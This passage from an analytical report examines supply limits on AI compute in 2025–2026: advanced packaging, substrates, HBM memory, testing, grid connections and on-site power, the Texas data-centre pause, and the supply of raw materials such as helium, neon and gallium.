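But packages keep growing, which uses up much of the new capacity. Engineers measure interposers in multiples of the reticle, the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC already makes 5.5-reticle packages, and more than 98% of them work, according to 周. It plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a wafer yields about 15 of the smaller interposers or about six of the larger ones. A plant that tripled its wafers while switching to the larger size would make only 18% more packages, although each would do more work.

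The substrate under the interposer spreads thousands of tiny contacts out to a spacing that a circuit board can handle. Firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan build it from alternating layers of copper and an insulating film. Nearly all of this film, called Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), comes from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. Bigger packages need bigger substrates with more layers, so a factory makes fewer substrates per day. Ibiden's next expansion will not start production until early 2028.

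The substrate's core also contains a special glass cloth, and the industry depends heavily on another Japanese firm, Nitto Boseki, to supply it. By January 2026, Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia and AMD were competing for that cloth. New substrate factories will therefore help only if the makers of film and cloth expand too.

Testing is the last step, after packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) go through a final test, a burn-in that stresses them so that weak ones fail early, a repeat test and a trial under realistic working conditions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA places fresh new orders with TSMC*, from 2024, reports that this testing took significantly longer than it did for the H100's generation. If testing time per chip doubles, the same machines handle half as many chips. Testing is one of the quicker steps to expand, though. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese testing firm,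 plans to start production at a new American site in April 2027, about six months after Nvidia announced the expansion.

### Where the limit lay in 2025 and 2026

Packaging was the early bottleneck of the AI boom. TweakTown's *NVIDIA ordering more CoWoS-L advanced packaging from TSMC* reports that in January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the available packaging capacity was "probably 4 times" what it had been less than two years before. By the end of that year, Epoch AI thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tighter constraint.

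Early in 2026 leading-edge wafers ran short too. Maruccia, in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that TSMC had turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, reportedly told investors that its most advanced lines could meet only a third of demand. The account of the refusals relies on unnamed sources, and another part of the report is already out of date. According to the same report, TSMC would convert a factory in Japan to 2-nanometre production for 2027, but by October TSMC was promising 3-nanometre production there in 2028 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). Still, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, found in July that leading-edge wafers and CoWoS were both still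 tight and that excess orders were going to other firms.

In September Micron's chief operating officer, Manish Bhatia, said that memory was "the chief constraint in AI", ahead of processor chips and electricity. Micron sells memory, so it has an interest in saying this. SK hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. That figure probably overstates the shortage, because buyers who expect to get only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need, sometimes from several suppliers at once.

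Customers' response to the shortage is better evidence. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix's management confirmed some customers were switching from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones to build more accelerators from a limited supply. Press reports named Nvidia as one of them. An accelerator with eight twelve-layer stacks uses 96 memory dies. With eight-layer stacks it uses 64, so the same number of dies equips 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory, though denser dies in the next generation of HBM should make up much of that loss. A company would be unlikely to accept weaker accelerators, or pay to package 50% more of them, unless it had more processors than it could equip with twelve-layer stacks.

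Prices also suggest that memory is in short supply. SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by a high-20s percentage in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Its total revenue grew by 32% over the same three months, so it can have shipped only a few per cent more memory, though unfavourable exchange rates slightly reduced the reported growth. SK hynix (2026) reported an operating margin of 80%. TSMC's prices are a weaker sign of shortage because the company allocates capacity according to customers' annual forecasts, so when capacity runs short it tends to refuse orders rather than raise prices sharply.

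Memory therefore looks like the most likely bottleneck of late 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say how much scarcer it was than processors or packaging. If the difference was small, abundant HBM would have added few accelerators. Smaller parts were also scarce. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reported in December that Broadcom had named circuit boards and the optical components that carry data between chips as limits on its output, but gave no quantities.

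Much of the press coverage of these shortages consists of forecasts, often from companies that profit from scarcity. The next table separates measured results from forecasts.

| Step | Measured, July to September 2026 | Plans and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 17 sold (Tom's Hardware) | ASML plans 30% more capacity for 2028 and may add to it, but expects unmet demand in 2027 and 2028 (IBTimes Australia) |
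| Leading-edge wafers | 2-nanometre chips made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, up from 3% a quarter before (Market Business News) | TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 (聯合新聞網) |
| TSMC's investment | $13.8 billion in the quarter (Market Business News) | Analysts expect $75 billion on average for 2027; TSMC gives no figure yet (张) |
| Memory | SK hynix's revenue up 32% on the previous quarter, nearly all of it from prices | SK hynix expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter (Hardwareluxx) and demand to exceed supply through 2030 |
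| Packaging | TSMC publishes no count of CoWoS packages | Tight through 2027 and 2028 (EconoTimes) |

Much of what TSMC spent in 2026 will produce chips only in 2027 or 2028, so investment in a given year doesn't measure that year's chip output.

### Why manufacturers hold back

Although memory makers have margins of 80%, SK hynix is expanding cautiously. It is bringing forward the shells of its new factories but will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The shells take the longest, so building them early shortens the wait for new capacity without committing the company to the machines, which make up most of the cost.

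The caution comes from the cost of owning a chip factory, which is nearly as high when the factory is idle as when it is busy. An illustrative factory might cost $20 billion, lose its value over five years and have capacity for 400,000 wafers a year. The building and machines would then cost $10,000 per wafer at full use and $20,000 at half use, but customers won't pay more in a slump. Memory makers went through this in 2022 and 2023, when demand collapsed and they cut production to stop prices falling. TSMC had idle lines after the pandemic spending boom ended, and Maruccia points out that it would again if AI companies ran out of money for their orders.

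Technology shares fell sharply in October 2026 because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, and SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, acknowledged that large customers were looking harder at the returns on their projects. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes both the present shortage and the risk of future overcapacity. A shortage can lead to overcapacity because factories started during it open years later, when demand may be lower.

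An AI developer, by contrast, loses a great deal if chips run short but very little if a supplier builds one factory too many. Unless the developer or the chip designer takes on some of the supplier's risk, the supplier will build less capacity than its customers want.

### Who gets the scarce parts

Customers take on that risk by paying early. Micron's long-term agreements are "take-or-pay", so a customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. By the end of September 2026, Micron had 26 of these agreements, backed by $32 billion in commitments, mostly cash deposits. Customers had by then claimed more than 75% of its output for 2027. SK hynix has similar agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), the company calls its DRAM and HBM effectively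 sold out through 2029, counting deals still under negotiation. Small firms that can't put down a deposit years ahead have to compete for the remaining supply.

Nvidia has gone furthest in reserving capacity. In mid-2025 it was booking the vast majority of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and had reportedly reserved an entire server factory in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly books entire server plant capacity through 2026*. Such reservations affect who receives chips and keep rivals off the same production lines, but they don't increase the number of chips made.

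In 2026 Nvidia also began paying for new factories on a large scale. Uko's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (2026) describes the company as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain. The October deals include a prepayment of billions of dollars for Ibiden's substrates and $1.1 billion for KYEC's testing, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AI半導体の基板生産能力を2.5倍に イビデンなど6社と供給体制強化* (2026). In November Nvidia said its agreements with Amkor were worth nearly $3 billion, and it added a deal with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) reports that Nvidia is also putting billions into more packaging lines at SPIL.

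| Supplier | What Nvidia is paying or contracting for | Planned increase | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYEC | Testing | Part of a doubling of Nvidia's test capacity | February to April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light | 15-fold, then a further doubling | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates | Not given | From the second quarter of 2027; complete by mid-2028 |
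| Ibiden | Substrates | One plant to three times its present capacity | From early 2028 |
| Kinsus | Substrates | More than 3.5 times the present capacity for Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Amkor | Interposer wafers in South Korea | More than 300% | End of 2028 |
| SPIL | Packaging | Not given | Mid-2029 |

Nvidia pays for so many steps at once because extra substrates would be wasted without the packaging and testing to go with them. It can do little to increase supply in 2027, since most of the new capacity, apart from testing and optical parts, arrives in 2028 or later. A developer that wants more accelerators before then has to get ones that would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

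Memory production will probably grow more slowly than the production steps Nvidia is funding. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to expand by around 25% in 2027, although high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can grow faster if manufacturers divert wafers from memory for phones and PCs. SK hynix also expects the electrical capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double that year.

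## Electric power as a limit on data centres

The grid connection that a data centre can get at a particular site by a particular date is usually scarcer than the energy it uses in a year or the power it draws at one moment. Cloud companies can therefore sign contracts for a great deal of electricity and still have nowhere to plug in their accelerators. People arguing about whether AI will run out of power often miss this because they mix up the three.

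### Energy, power and connections

Most of the figures in this debate come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. Measured by annual energy, AI is still small. A training run like the illustrative one with 100,000 accelerators uses 336 GWh, which the world gets through in about six minutes at the 2025 rate of 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. (One terawatt-hour is 1,000 GWh.)

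Data centres, including those that run no AI, used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to IEA text republished by REGlobal. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh and reports that consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in a year. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. By November the agency's projection was 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

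Data centres' electricity use is very unevenly spread. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* cites an earlier IEA projection that American data centres would use 425 TWh in 2030, 130% more than in 2024. That implies they used about 185 TWh in 2024, or 45% of the world total. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, according to Van de Graaf's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025).

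Power is the rate at which a site uses energy. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 equals an average of 55 GW. They have the capacity to draw much more, about 120 GW in late 2026 according to the IEA figures in Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), partly because operators install servers gradually and often request a bigger connection than they need at first.

A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW, whereas a large AI site can exceed 100 MW, according to the IEA. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, were ready by September 2026, and that Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 MW. Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW campus. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites by satellite and puts their combined capacity at 17 GW in September 2026,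 ten times as much as two years earlier. It puts their capacity at about 50 GW once construction is complete.

A grid connection is harder to get than energy or generating capacity. Before connecting a large customer, a grid operator checks whether its lines, substations and power stations could still serve everyone in the busiest hour of the year, even if a major line or power station failed. If they couldn't, the customer has to wait until more are built. A grid can therefore have spare electricity on most days and still be unable to connect a data centre.

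Requests for grid connections now exceed peak demand in both Texas and the United Kingdom. In Texas, large customers have asked for 474 GW, while the record peak on the state's grid is a little over 90 GW. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than current national peak demand.

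Most of the data centres for which developers request power will never be built. McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that requests are nine times as large as credible projects. Until recently, a developer could apply with a few million dollars, hoping to sell the site at a profit, and could file for the same project in several places. These speculative requests take up places in the queue and complicate equipment orders for real projects.

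### What a delay costs

Developers worry more about the wait for power than its price, because electricity costs little compared with the hardware it runs. As an illustration, a 1 GW data centre might use newer accelerators, which draw more power than an H100, at 2 kW each including cooling and surrounding equipment. Electricity would cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and each accelerator would cost $40,000, including its share of the server, and last five years.

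Accelerators = 1,000,000 kW / 2 kW = 500,000
Electricity for each = 2 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $1,400 a year
Hardware for each = $40,000 / 5 = $8,000 a year
Total for each = $9,400 a year

If the price of electricity doubles, the total rises by about 15%, to $10,800, which adds $700 million a year across the site. If the price stays the same but the connection arrives six months late, when the accelerators are already in the warehouse, the idle hardware costs $2 billion before counting lost sales. That is nearly three years' worth of the extra electricity bill.

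The hardware figure may well be too low. The IEA (2026) puts the full capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power station. At 2 kW per accelerator, that comes to $80,000 to $100,000 for each one. If the developer spreads that cost over five years, doubling the electricity price adds only 7 or 8% to the total cost.

A developer will usually take expensive power now over cheap power later, but it may have to wait for equipment and transmission lines. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's April report, gives waiting times for the main equipment, and the IEA estimated in 2025 how long new transmission lines take.

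| What the developer waits for | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New high-voltage line in an advanced economy | 4 to 8 years | IEA |
| Gas turbine, which burns gas to drive a generator | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Transformer, which changes the voltage between grid and site | 2 to 3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| High-end memory, for comparison | 1 to 2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

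A developer can order everything at once, so the longest wait determines when the data centre can open. A site near a power line with enough spare capacity may need only a transformer, while a site that needs a new line may wait so long that the accelerators originally planned for it become obsolete.

Orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025, but manufacturers, like the memory makers, are expanding cautiously, mostly inside existing factories.

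### Generating power on site

The disagreement over power is mostly about how far developers can get around these waits. Chris Seiple of the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie is pessimistic, and in *Powering the data boom* he calls access to reliable electricity the biggest constraint on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI is more optimistic and expects developers to manage with on-site gas generators, batteries, lower consumption at peak hours and new locations.

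The most detailed case for on-site power comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market and so benefits from interest in it. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. "Behind-the-meter" power is generated on the customer's side of the meter that measures electricity from the grid. Some of these sites have no grid connection, while others run on their own generators until the connection arrives and then keep them as backup.

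Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for an off-grid site at roughly $5 billion per gigawatt, about a tenth of what the IEA's figures imply for the data centre itself. They also say that selling AI output can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, so a developer recovers the plant's cost in 20 days. That revenue figure looks like a best case in which every chip serves paying customers at high prices. But even a tenth of it would equal the plant's cost in six months, so other costs would have to be enormous for the plant's cost to stop a developer from building.

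Developers have avoided the queue for large turbines partly by buying other kinds of generators. In a year the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders rose from 12 to 22, most of them makers of piston engines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was about to open in September, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they can produce over 2.1 GW, while the servers draw 1.4 GW.

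The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. Part of that surplus runs the cooling, and the rest covers breakdowns and repairs, since an isolated site can't draw power from elsewhere. Even then, some developers plan for only 99% or 99.9% availability while off the grid, or about 88 or 9 hours a year without power.

It is uncertain how much of this capacity will be running, and when. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to serve data centres by 2030. The orders that SemiAnalysis counts would supply 44 to 58 GW of demand, after the same allowance for spare capacity. The IEA's figure is lower partly because it made its estimate in April, before most of the second-quarter orders, and probably also because some projects will be delayed or cancelled. Holbrook and colleagues themselves describe late pipelines, labour shortages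 and a growing second-hand market in turbines from cancelled projects. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so most large AI sites would still depend on the grid that year.

Proposals for new power plants are growing much faster than construction. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, by August 2026 developers had proposed about 180 GW of gas-fired capacity for American data centres, nearly as much as the whole European Union has installed. In April, the IEA found that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracked were clearing land or under construction.

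Generators also need air permits, which can take a year or more even in the fastest states. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a single pollutant faces a full federal-style review with modelling and public comment. xAI responded by putting its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

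Batteries and flexible demand may help more than their limited news coverage suggests. The load of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second, for instance when thousands of chips pause their calculations at the same time to exchange data. Batteries smooth these swings and can also power a site during the grid's busiest hours. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

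If a site promises to stop drawing power from the grid in those hours, the grid operator has less to build before connecting it. In the worked example, shutting down for 50 hours a year would waste about $23 million of hardware time, while waiting a year for an unconditional connection would waste $4 billion. Accepting the shutdowns is easy for a developer training a model, since training can stop and resume, but harder for one serving customers at all hours, who would need batteries, backup generators or spare chips elsewhere.

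### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It also paused its first joint study of large customers, known as Batch Zero, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Texas had been expected to be an easy place to build because it had cheap gas, plenty of wind and a government that welcomed data centres.

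On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Developers need those permits to burn their own gas, so they could not avoid the pause on connections by generating power on site. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. Its audit reports were due on 10 December.

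The pause may continue after the audit ends. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election and takes office in January, has promised to keep data centres on hold until legislators pass stricter rules.

When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW, about 60% of the total capacity. It conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW, in the top tier of Batch Zero and another 158, with 127.9 GW, in a tier that needs further study. (These add up to slightly more than the 474 GW reported in August.) The top tier alone equals nearly three quarters of the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served.

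The pause gives both sides of the dispute some support. A developer with unlimited money could not have bought a connection approval from ERCOT that autumn, and for eight weeks could not count on an air permit either. On the other hand, the cause was a flood of doubtful requests and public anger over bills, water and pollution, rather than a shortage of electricity in Texas. Building also continued during the pause. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene came online around 1 November, though Oracle, which is responsible for the site, hasn't confirmed this. A freeze of a few months mostly affects data centres that would have opened in 2027 or later, so the resulting loss of compute won't be visible for some time.

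Several places have restricted new data centres, so developers turned away from one have fewer alternatives. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* appeared within days of news that Loudoun County in northern Virginia, part of the world's densest cluster of data centres, had voted to pause new applications. Singapore stopped approvals in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator froze new projects in 2022 unless they could generate their own power.

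Remote sites would meet less opposition, but few developers have chosen them so far. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large American AI sites under construction, 19 of them within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

The need for cooling water also limits where data centres can be built. A large one can need millions of gallons a day, and Van de Graaf writes that developers have put two thirds of new American centres since 2022 in regions already short of water. Developers can use much less water by cooling with sealed loops and outside air instead of evaporation, though this takes somewhat more electricity. Water is therefore more a reason to refuse or redesign a particular site than a limit on AI as a whole.

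### Whether power was the bottleneck in 2026

Chip supply probably limited AI more than electric power did worldwide in 2026. Memory was sold out, and customers accepted weaker accelerators to stretch the supply. If power had been the tighter limit, suppliers should have had accelerators left over. McKinsey likewise finds that requests for power often exceed what the available chips could use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because buyers order chips long before they know whether a site will open on time, and some accelerators sold in 2026 may sit unused.

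Still, it fits the rest of the evidence better than the claim that power is the tightest limit. The capacity of the AI sites that the IEA tracks grew tenfold in two years, so developers were finding power. Power did determine where they built, how long they waited and what they paid. In its November outlook, the agency lists power equipment, memory and advanced packaging as the bottlenecks that hold back its projection, but does not rank them. If chip supply eases before grid capacity does, power could easily become the tighter limit.

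### The United States and China

Electric power is less of a limit on data centres in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. In 2024 China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, against roughly 50 GW in the United States. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power, but the difference is large even after allowing for this.

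The two countries' data centres also use different fuels, which affects the queues. The IEA expects American data centres to get about 60% of their electricity from gas by 2030, according to TRT Haber. China's AI data centres will get about half of theirs from coal and most of the rest from renewables, with very little from gas. So for AI, the worldwide shortage of gas turbines is largely an American problem. Chinese developers still need lines and transformers in the right places, and national totals don't show how long any one developer waits.

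Plentiful power helps China most when it uses chips that are less efficient than Nvidia's best. In the worked example, an accelerator that needs twice the electricity for the same work adds about 15% to the cost, as doubling the electricity price would. A developer can absorb that increase, but cheap electricity doesn't make up for accelerators the developer can't get.

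## Raw materials that cost little but cannot be left out

The helium used in chipmaking accounts for a far smaller share of an accelerator's cost than electricity does. Doubling the price of helium would not noticeably raise that cost, but a chip factory without helium would have to stop. Several other materials also cost very little, and production would stop without them too. Whether losing one of them would threaten AI depends on what the material does, who else buys it and how soon anyone could replace the lost supply.

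### What each material does

Chipmaking needs quartz both as the source of silicon and for the crucibles in which the silicon is melted. Smelters turn ordinary quartz into silicon metal, and a few firms purify a small part of that metal for wafers. A wafer maker then melts the purified silicon in a quartz crucible and draws a single large crystal from the melt. At more than 1,400°C, impurities in the crucible would seep into the silicon, so the crucible must be made of high-purity quartz. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), published by the US Geological Survey (USGS), defines this as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Crucibles usually crack as they cool, so wafer makers constantly need new ones.

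Neon and helium are not in the finished chip, so an analyst who lists only what an accelerator contains will miss both. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. Even the most advanced factories use these older machines to print many of a chip's layers and keep extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the finest. Helium carries heat away quickly and doesn't react with anything, so chipmakers cool the wafer during etching by passing helium behind it. They also use helium to carry other gases and to find leaks. At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40–50% of the machines use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

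Tungsten fills microscopic contacts between the transistors and the wiring above them, which is mostly copper. Data centres use far more copper outside the chips, in cables, transformers and cooling equipment. Van de Graaf writes that one very large data centre campus can contain nearly as much copper as a midsize mine produces in a year. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into strong magnets for hard disks, fans and the motors that position wafers in lithography machines. Chipmakers also polish wafers with cerium oxide and protect the insides of etching machines with yttrium compounds.

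An AI accelerator's processor die is silicon and works without gallium. People often describe gallium and germanium as ingredients of AI chips, partly because China has restricted their export, but this is mostly wrong for the processor itself. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) reports that integrated circuits account for 73% of American gallium consumption, but these circuits are made of gallium arsenide or gallium nitride and are used mainly in radio equipment and in power electronics, which convert electricity from one voltage to another. Most of the remaining gallium goes into lasers, LEDs and other optical parts.

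Germanium was once the main material for transistors. Silicon then began to replace it, and demand shifted to optical fibre and infrared equipment, according to USGS's *Germanium Statistics and Information*. Germanium still plays a small role in modern processors because chipmakers grow very thin layers of silicon-germanium when they make advanced transistors.

A single accelerator can compute without gallium, but a cluster of 100,000 needs gallium-based lasers to send data between racks, because copper cables carry signals at the required speeds for only a few metres. A total loss of gallium would therefore limit the size of clusters before it limited the number of chips. Van de Graaf cites an estimate that data centres could account for more than a tenth of the world's gallium demand by 2030, compared with about 2% for copper and silicon.

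| Material | If nobody could buy any more | Partial substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | No crucibles, so no new wafers | Synthetic silica, at a higher cost |
| Silicon | No wafers | None for today's processors |
| Neon | Deep-ultraviolet lithography stops | None in these lasers, though factories can recycle the gas |
| Helium | Etching and many other steps stop | None at an affordable price; recycling helps |
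| Tungsten | Chipmakers have to redesign the contacts | Molybdenum or cobalt in some places |
| Copper | Chip wiring and most electrical equipment stop | Aluminium for some cables and power lines |
| Rare earths | Machine parts and polishing compounds run out | Ferrite magnets, with about a tenth of the strength |
| Gallium | Processors continue, but lasers and efficient power supplies run short | Indium phosphide in some lasers; silicon in power supplies |
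| Germanium | New optical fibre runs short and advanced transistors need redesigning | Other kinds of glass in some fibre and infrared equipment |

### Why a high price does little harm

Akimitsu bases his point about cheap but indispensable inputs on a standard result from economics:

percentage rise in the product's cost = input's cost share × percentage rise in the input's price

An input that accounts for 0.01% of the cost of a $40,000 accelerator costs $4. A tenfold rise in its price would be a 900% increase.

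0.01% × 900% = 0.09%

The accelerator now costs $36 more, assuming the manufacturer keeps using the same amount of the input. Using less would make the increase even smaller, but the manufacturer could not make the accelerator without the input.

The world's entire output of gallium, 900 tonnes, would have cost about $520 million at the $580 per kilogram that American importers paid in 2025. That is less than 0.1% of the $730 billion that large technology companies were set to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

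Gallium's share of the cost, however, depends on the stage of the supply chain. American imports of gallium arsenide wafers cost about $1,090 per kilogram, based on Schnebele's figures. Gallium makes up 48% of the compound's weight, so at a gallium price of $580 per kilogram it accounts for roughly a quarter of the wafer's value. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the cost of these wafers would more than triple. A laser maker could pass the increase on to a data-centre builder, who would hardly notice it, but a wafer maker bound by fixed-price contracts might go bankrupt before it could raise its prices.

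### Who goes without in a shortage

The small cost share also protects AI chip production, because chipmakers can pay almost any price for these materials. In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of the credit-rating firm Moody's argues that chip companies can outbid nearly all other users of helium. They use about a quarter of the world's supply, so if 30% of it disappeared, the remaining 70% would still be nearly three times what they need.

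largest loss chipmakers can absorb = 100% − their share of total use

For helium this comes to 75%, before counting stockpiles. Makers of AI chips have some further protection because they can outbid makers of cheaper chips. On this reasoning, a shortage would first cut supplies for party balloons, welding and university laboratories, and only a near-total cut-off would stop AI chip production.

Chipmakers are less protected from a shortage when they already use most of the material. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, estimates that semiconductors account for 67% of American krypton use and 32% of American neon use. If the krypton share were the same worldwide, losing more than a third of the supply would leave chipmakers short even if every other buyer stopped using it.

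Outbidding also works only if sellers are free to sell to the highest bidder. Gas suppliers with long-term contracts often ration customers according to their past purchases, and a government that bans exports to a rival does so regardless of the price offered.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how far a few countries dominate each stage of supply. The index squares each country's percentage share and adds the results, so one country with the whole market scores 10,000 and four countries with equal shares score 2,500.

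| Material | Reserves in the ground | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |

Cobalt and graphite matter to AI mainly through batteries, but they show the same pattern. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but holds barely 1% of the reserves.

Companies can build refineries almost anywhere, unlike mines, which have to be where the ore is. Refining has therefore gathered where electricity is cheap, pollution rules are loose or governments support the industry. Big plants also have lower costs per tonne than small ones. A newcomer needs a supply of ore and committed customers before it builds, and even then an established refiner can cut its prices until the newcomer gives up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium between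 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese metal was available.

Akimitsu concludes that this concentration comes from investment rather than geology, so policy can change it. The reserve figures support this, but change would be slow. He cites an estimate that a new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and its ore still needs a refinery.

A country's share of production can also overstate the risk to chip supply. China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal, but most of that goes into aluminium alloys, chemicals and solar panels. Chip wafers need a small amount of extremely pure silicon, which comes largely from firms in Germany, the United States and Japan. If Chinese silicon metal disappeared, those firms could pay far more than an aluminium foundry for the remaining supply.

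### By-products

There are no gallium mines. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, recover gallium from their processing liquid, and some zinc smelters could recover it too. A tonne of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium, worth $29 at $580 per kilogram, and refineries can't recover all of it. Four or five tonnes of bauxite make a tonne of aluminium, which sells for well over $2,000, so no company will mine much more bauxite just for the gallium.

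Higher prices can still lead existing refineries to add recovery equipment, but so far they have had little effect. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), the Chinese price rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. China still produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Companies had announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but output outside China, Russia and Japan remained at zero.

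There was enough raw material to make more gallium. Akimitsu cites a peer-reviewed estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the current gallium output. Schnebele lists about 100 tonnes of idle yearly capacity in countries such as Germany and Kazakhstan, while the United States consumes 19 tonnes of gallium metal a year, not counting imported wafers. Owners may be reluctant to restart these plants because China could make 1,600 tonnes a year, nearly twice current world output, and push the price back down.

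Helium is mostly a by-product of natural gas production, and neon comes from plants that separate air, often to supply oxygen to steelworks. A disruption in the gas or steel industry can therefore cut off chipmakers' supply of helium or neon, however much they are willing to pay.

### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Ukraine's neon industry developed around Soviet-era steelworks. When Russia invaded in February 2022, two Ukrainian firms, Ingas and Cryoin, were purifying roughly half of the neon that the world's chip factories used, by widely quoted estimates. Both stopped production within weeks.

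Chipmakers held stocks of neon, generally estimated to last weeks or months, and many had looked for other suppliers after prices spiked in 2014. South Korea responded to the new shortage by diversifying its suppliers and starting domestic production, according to EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Goodin estimates that American neon consumption rose from 180 to 190 million litres in 2022 and reached 230 million in 2025, although Russian and Ukrainian supply was still limited. No major chipmaker reported cutting production for lack of neon.

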